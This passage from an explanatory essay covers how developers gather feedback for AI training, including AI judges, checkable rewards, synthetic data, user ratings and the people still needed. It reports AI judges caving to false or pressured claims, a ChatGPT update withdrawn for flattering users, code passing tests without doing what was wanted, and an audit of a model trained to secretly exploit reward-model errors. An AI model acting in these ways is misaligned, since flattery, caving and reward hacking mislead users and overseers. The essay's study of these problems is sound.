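In **AI feedback**, a developer writes principles that an AI model uses to compare answers. Constitutional AI, a version Anthropic introduced in 2022, used AI judgments to train for harmlessness but kept human comparisons for helpfulness. AI judgments are cheap and don't depend on annotators staying in their jobs. But one model asked a thousand times tends to repeat the same mistake, so its errors are less likely to cancel out than independent mistakes by a thousand annotators.

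AI judges can also be unreliable. Wu asked fifteen models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead pressed models to abandon their choice, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, which are well behind the best models available in late 2026. Training also doesn't normally involve disputing the judge's choices, so these percentages are not rates of wrong labels.

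In a similar test, Wu secretly swapped the answers that 50 people had chosen and asked them to explain their choices. They noticed only 9% of the swaps. Asking annotators to review their past decisions may therefore catch few errors.

**Checkable rewards.** The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it trained its R1 model using automatic rules to check answers in mathematics and programming, and reward models based on human preferences for more general requests. Someone also has to decide what the automatic checks test, and code can pass every test and still do something its user didn't want.

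**Synthetic data** consists of prompts, answers and comparisons written by models, which can produce them in enormous numbers. It helps a developer apply a known preference to more situations, but it adds no information about what people want. If a developer fitted a reward model to the 60 people remaining in the last row of the earlier example, then used it to label a million new comparisons, the labels would still reflect 43% support for X.

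When a small panel of specialists writes the grading criteria, a developer needs far fewer people, but a mistake in the criteria then affects every answer the AI model grades.

Developers also have reasons to be wary of feedback from large numbers of users. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper about a chatbot already in public use, describes a model that predicted when users would give a thumbs-up. Its scores agreed well with those of the chatbot's main reward model, but training directly on them would have rewarded the wrong things. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question, so the scores favoured long answers. Users also tended to give ratings at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers used the scores only as an extra factor when ranking candidate answers.

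OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users too much. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its automated tests and a trial with users looked good. In this case, the judgment of a few experts was more reliable than a much larger set of user ratings.

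### Where developers still need people

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons to ask annotators for judgments, which helps show which work needs many people. Annotators may stand in for the designers and apply their standards, in which case it doesn't matter whether the annotators represent the public. They may supply evidence the designers lack, such as whether a medical answer is correct. Or they may have a right to decide, as members of the public affected by the model, in which case they need to be representative.

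| Task | People needed | Can pay replace goodwill? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing principles | A small staff and outside advisers | Mostly |
| Validating AI graders | A few specialists in each field | Mostly, if enough exist |
| Deciding contested values | Hundreds or thousands of ordinary people | Only partly |
| Auditing a model's behaviour | Small expert teams | Mostly |
| Finding rare faults in everyday use | Very large numbers of users | No |

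A few people can write a model's principles. A small group of Anthropic staff wrote the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026, with comments from outside experts. The public can also take part, as about 1,000 people did for the principles in Sana and colleagues' test, contributing 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. That is a large group for a research project but tiny compared with the audience of Reddit or Stack Overflow.

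Checking an AI grader takes fewer human judgments than having people do all the grading. If experts check 1,000 of its decisions and agree with 90%, the developer knows the true rate of agreement to within about two percentage points, even if the grader scores a million answers. The developer has to repeat the check for each field and whenever the grader or the model changes. Each expert's judgment counts for much more than an ordinary annotator's, so losing a few careful experts, or having them secretly use AI, could do more harm than losing thousands of casual raters.

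Pay is less effective for gathering feedback on contested values, because the developer needs particular groups of people to take part. Suppose the people who most distrust AI companies refuse. The developer can make the panel look representative by replacing them with others of the same age, education and religion. But if distrust goes along with different views about how AI should behave, the panel will still give the wrong answer, as in the departure example. Higher pay may persuade some of the people who refused, but others may agree only if they believe the company will use their answers as it promised.

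Auditors look for problems that ordinary training and testing have missed. In March 2025 Anthropic described an exercise in which it trained a model to pursue the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, then asked four teams to investigate. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, did not. Such audits require skill and access but not large numbers of volunteers. Outsiders usually have neither the data nor the instructions that annotators followed, so, as Lambert notes, they can't check whether a finished model behaves as those instructions require.

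Small teams are much less likely to find rare faults that nobody has thought to look for. If a fault appears once in 10,000 conversations, a team that reads 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A million conversations would contain about 100 examples. AI monitors can read all of those conversations, but they may miss a fault that they share with the model or that only the user could recognise, such as wrong advice about the user's own job. If one affected user in 50 reported the problem, the developer would get about two reports. It would get fewer or none if users had stopped rating answers, or had turned off data sharing because they distrust the company.
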